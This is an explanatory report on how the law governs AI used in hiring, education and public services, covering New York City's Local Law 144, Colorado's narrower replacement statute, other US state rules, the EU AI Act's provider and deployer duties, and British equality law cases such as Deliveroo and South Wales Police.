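New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was an early attempt to make employers test hiring software. An employer must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In the notice, the employer must tell candidates that they can request an alternative process or an accommodation, though the city's rules do not require it to provide the alternative. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day.

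New York City's AI hiring law has large gaps. It does not require an audit by age or disability, and it sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Some of the rest may have broken the law and some may not have been covered by it, but outsiders can't tell which.

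The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers.

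The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that it declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to look for unreported violations or to investigate fully the ones the auditors had found. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected applicant cannot know that an audit was badly done.

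Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. The AI company xAI challenged the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops both requirements (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

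The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers education, employment and healthcare, among other fields. An organisation must give notice that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask for human review and for corrections to wrong facts, though not to a score or prediction.

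The law sets an unusually demanding standard for that review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, have access to the main evidence, and not simply default to the software's answer. But an organisation only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a large employer could argue that it doesn't have to review thousands of rejections.

The law also exempts routine student support that doesn't materially influence a decision about access to education. A college might be exempt if it uses a dropout score to offer tutoring, but probably not if it uses the score to keep students off a course.

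Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. People can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and in those cases the Act divides fault between the developer and the user of a system. It also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, such as terms that shift a vendor's costs to a college or employer.

Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules. Enforcement could also start late because xAI's lawsuit is still pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act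 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Other states have mostly extended their existing discrimination or privacy laws.

| State | What the rules do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California, employment | Apply discrimination law to automated systems and to vendors acting as agents, and require records for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | Ban AI use that has a discriminatory effect in employment, ban postcodes as a proxy, and require notice | 1 January 2026 |
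| Connecticut | Bar employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026 |
| California, privacy | Give people notice, information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out of automated decisions | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois rule may matter most as federal enforcement shrinks, because it covers discriminatory effects, not just intent. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls Connecticut's provision the strictest of any state's on employer liability. That seems overstated, since blaming the software was not a recognised defence before.

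California's employment rules give employers a reason to test their tools for bias, because a court can consider evidence of such testing, or its absence. An employer that wants credit for its tests will generally have to disclose them, so it can't also rely on the privilege that protected Workday's tests. Under the same rules, a tool that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against disabled people. All these state rules are too new for there to be evidence that they have changed whom employers select. A presidential order challenging state AI laws adds to the uncertainty, as Lowenstein Sandler notes, though an order alone can't repeal a state statute.

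### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. It classes as high-risk most systems that screen job applicants, decide on admission to education, grade students or triage emergency patients, along with AI in many medical devices. The Act places duties on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
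|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Assess risks, and check the data for gaps and likely biases | If it provides a public service, assess the effect on people's rights |
| Before use | Document the system, test its accuracy and make it accessible to disabled people | Train the people who will oversee it, and inform staff and those it will judge |
| In use | Monitor the product and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, keep logs for at least six months and explain decisions on request |

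These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of them, but an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody can yet judge how well regulators will enforce the duties. Providers of most hiring and education systems will certify their own compliance, so the duties' effect will depend heavily on whether regulators check.

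Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Using AI to score how happy an applicant looks in a video interview is therefore illegal, even if the system treats all groups equally.

The Act also eases a conflict between bias testing and privacy law. EU data protection rules generally forbid processing data on ethnicity, health or disability, which developers may need to find bias. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age don't have this special protection, so checking for bias on those grounds is simpler.

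Older European laws already apply to some of these systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated through software that ranked riders for shifts. The software lowered the ranking of riders who missed a booked shift, even if they were ill or on strike. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. A vendor in Europe would therefore find it hard to argue, as Workday does, that only its customers make decisions.

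### Great Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies mainly on the Equality Act 2010. A rule that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Schools and health services must plan for disabled people's needs in advance, but an employer must make adjustments only once it knows, or should know, that an applicant needs them.

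The Act also allows a limited preference that US law would generally forbid. When two candidates are equally qualified, an employer may choose the one from an under-represented group, provided it doesn't do so automatically. An employer couldn't have software add a fixed number of points to the scores of candidates from that group, but a recruiter could use the preference to choose between two finalists.

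Public bodies have a duty to consider equality before they act, and courts have applied this duty to software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by never properly checking whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the system was biased. A state school or hospital that buys a scoring system without asking for results by group could face the same challenge.

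Private employers have no such duty, so workers depend on individual claims. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to Uber Eats after its automated face checks failed to recognise him. Britain's equality regulator and a union helped pay for his case. He received a settlement in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software discriminated.
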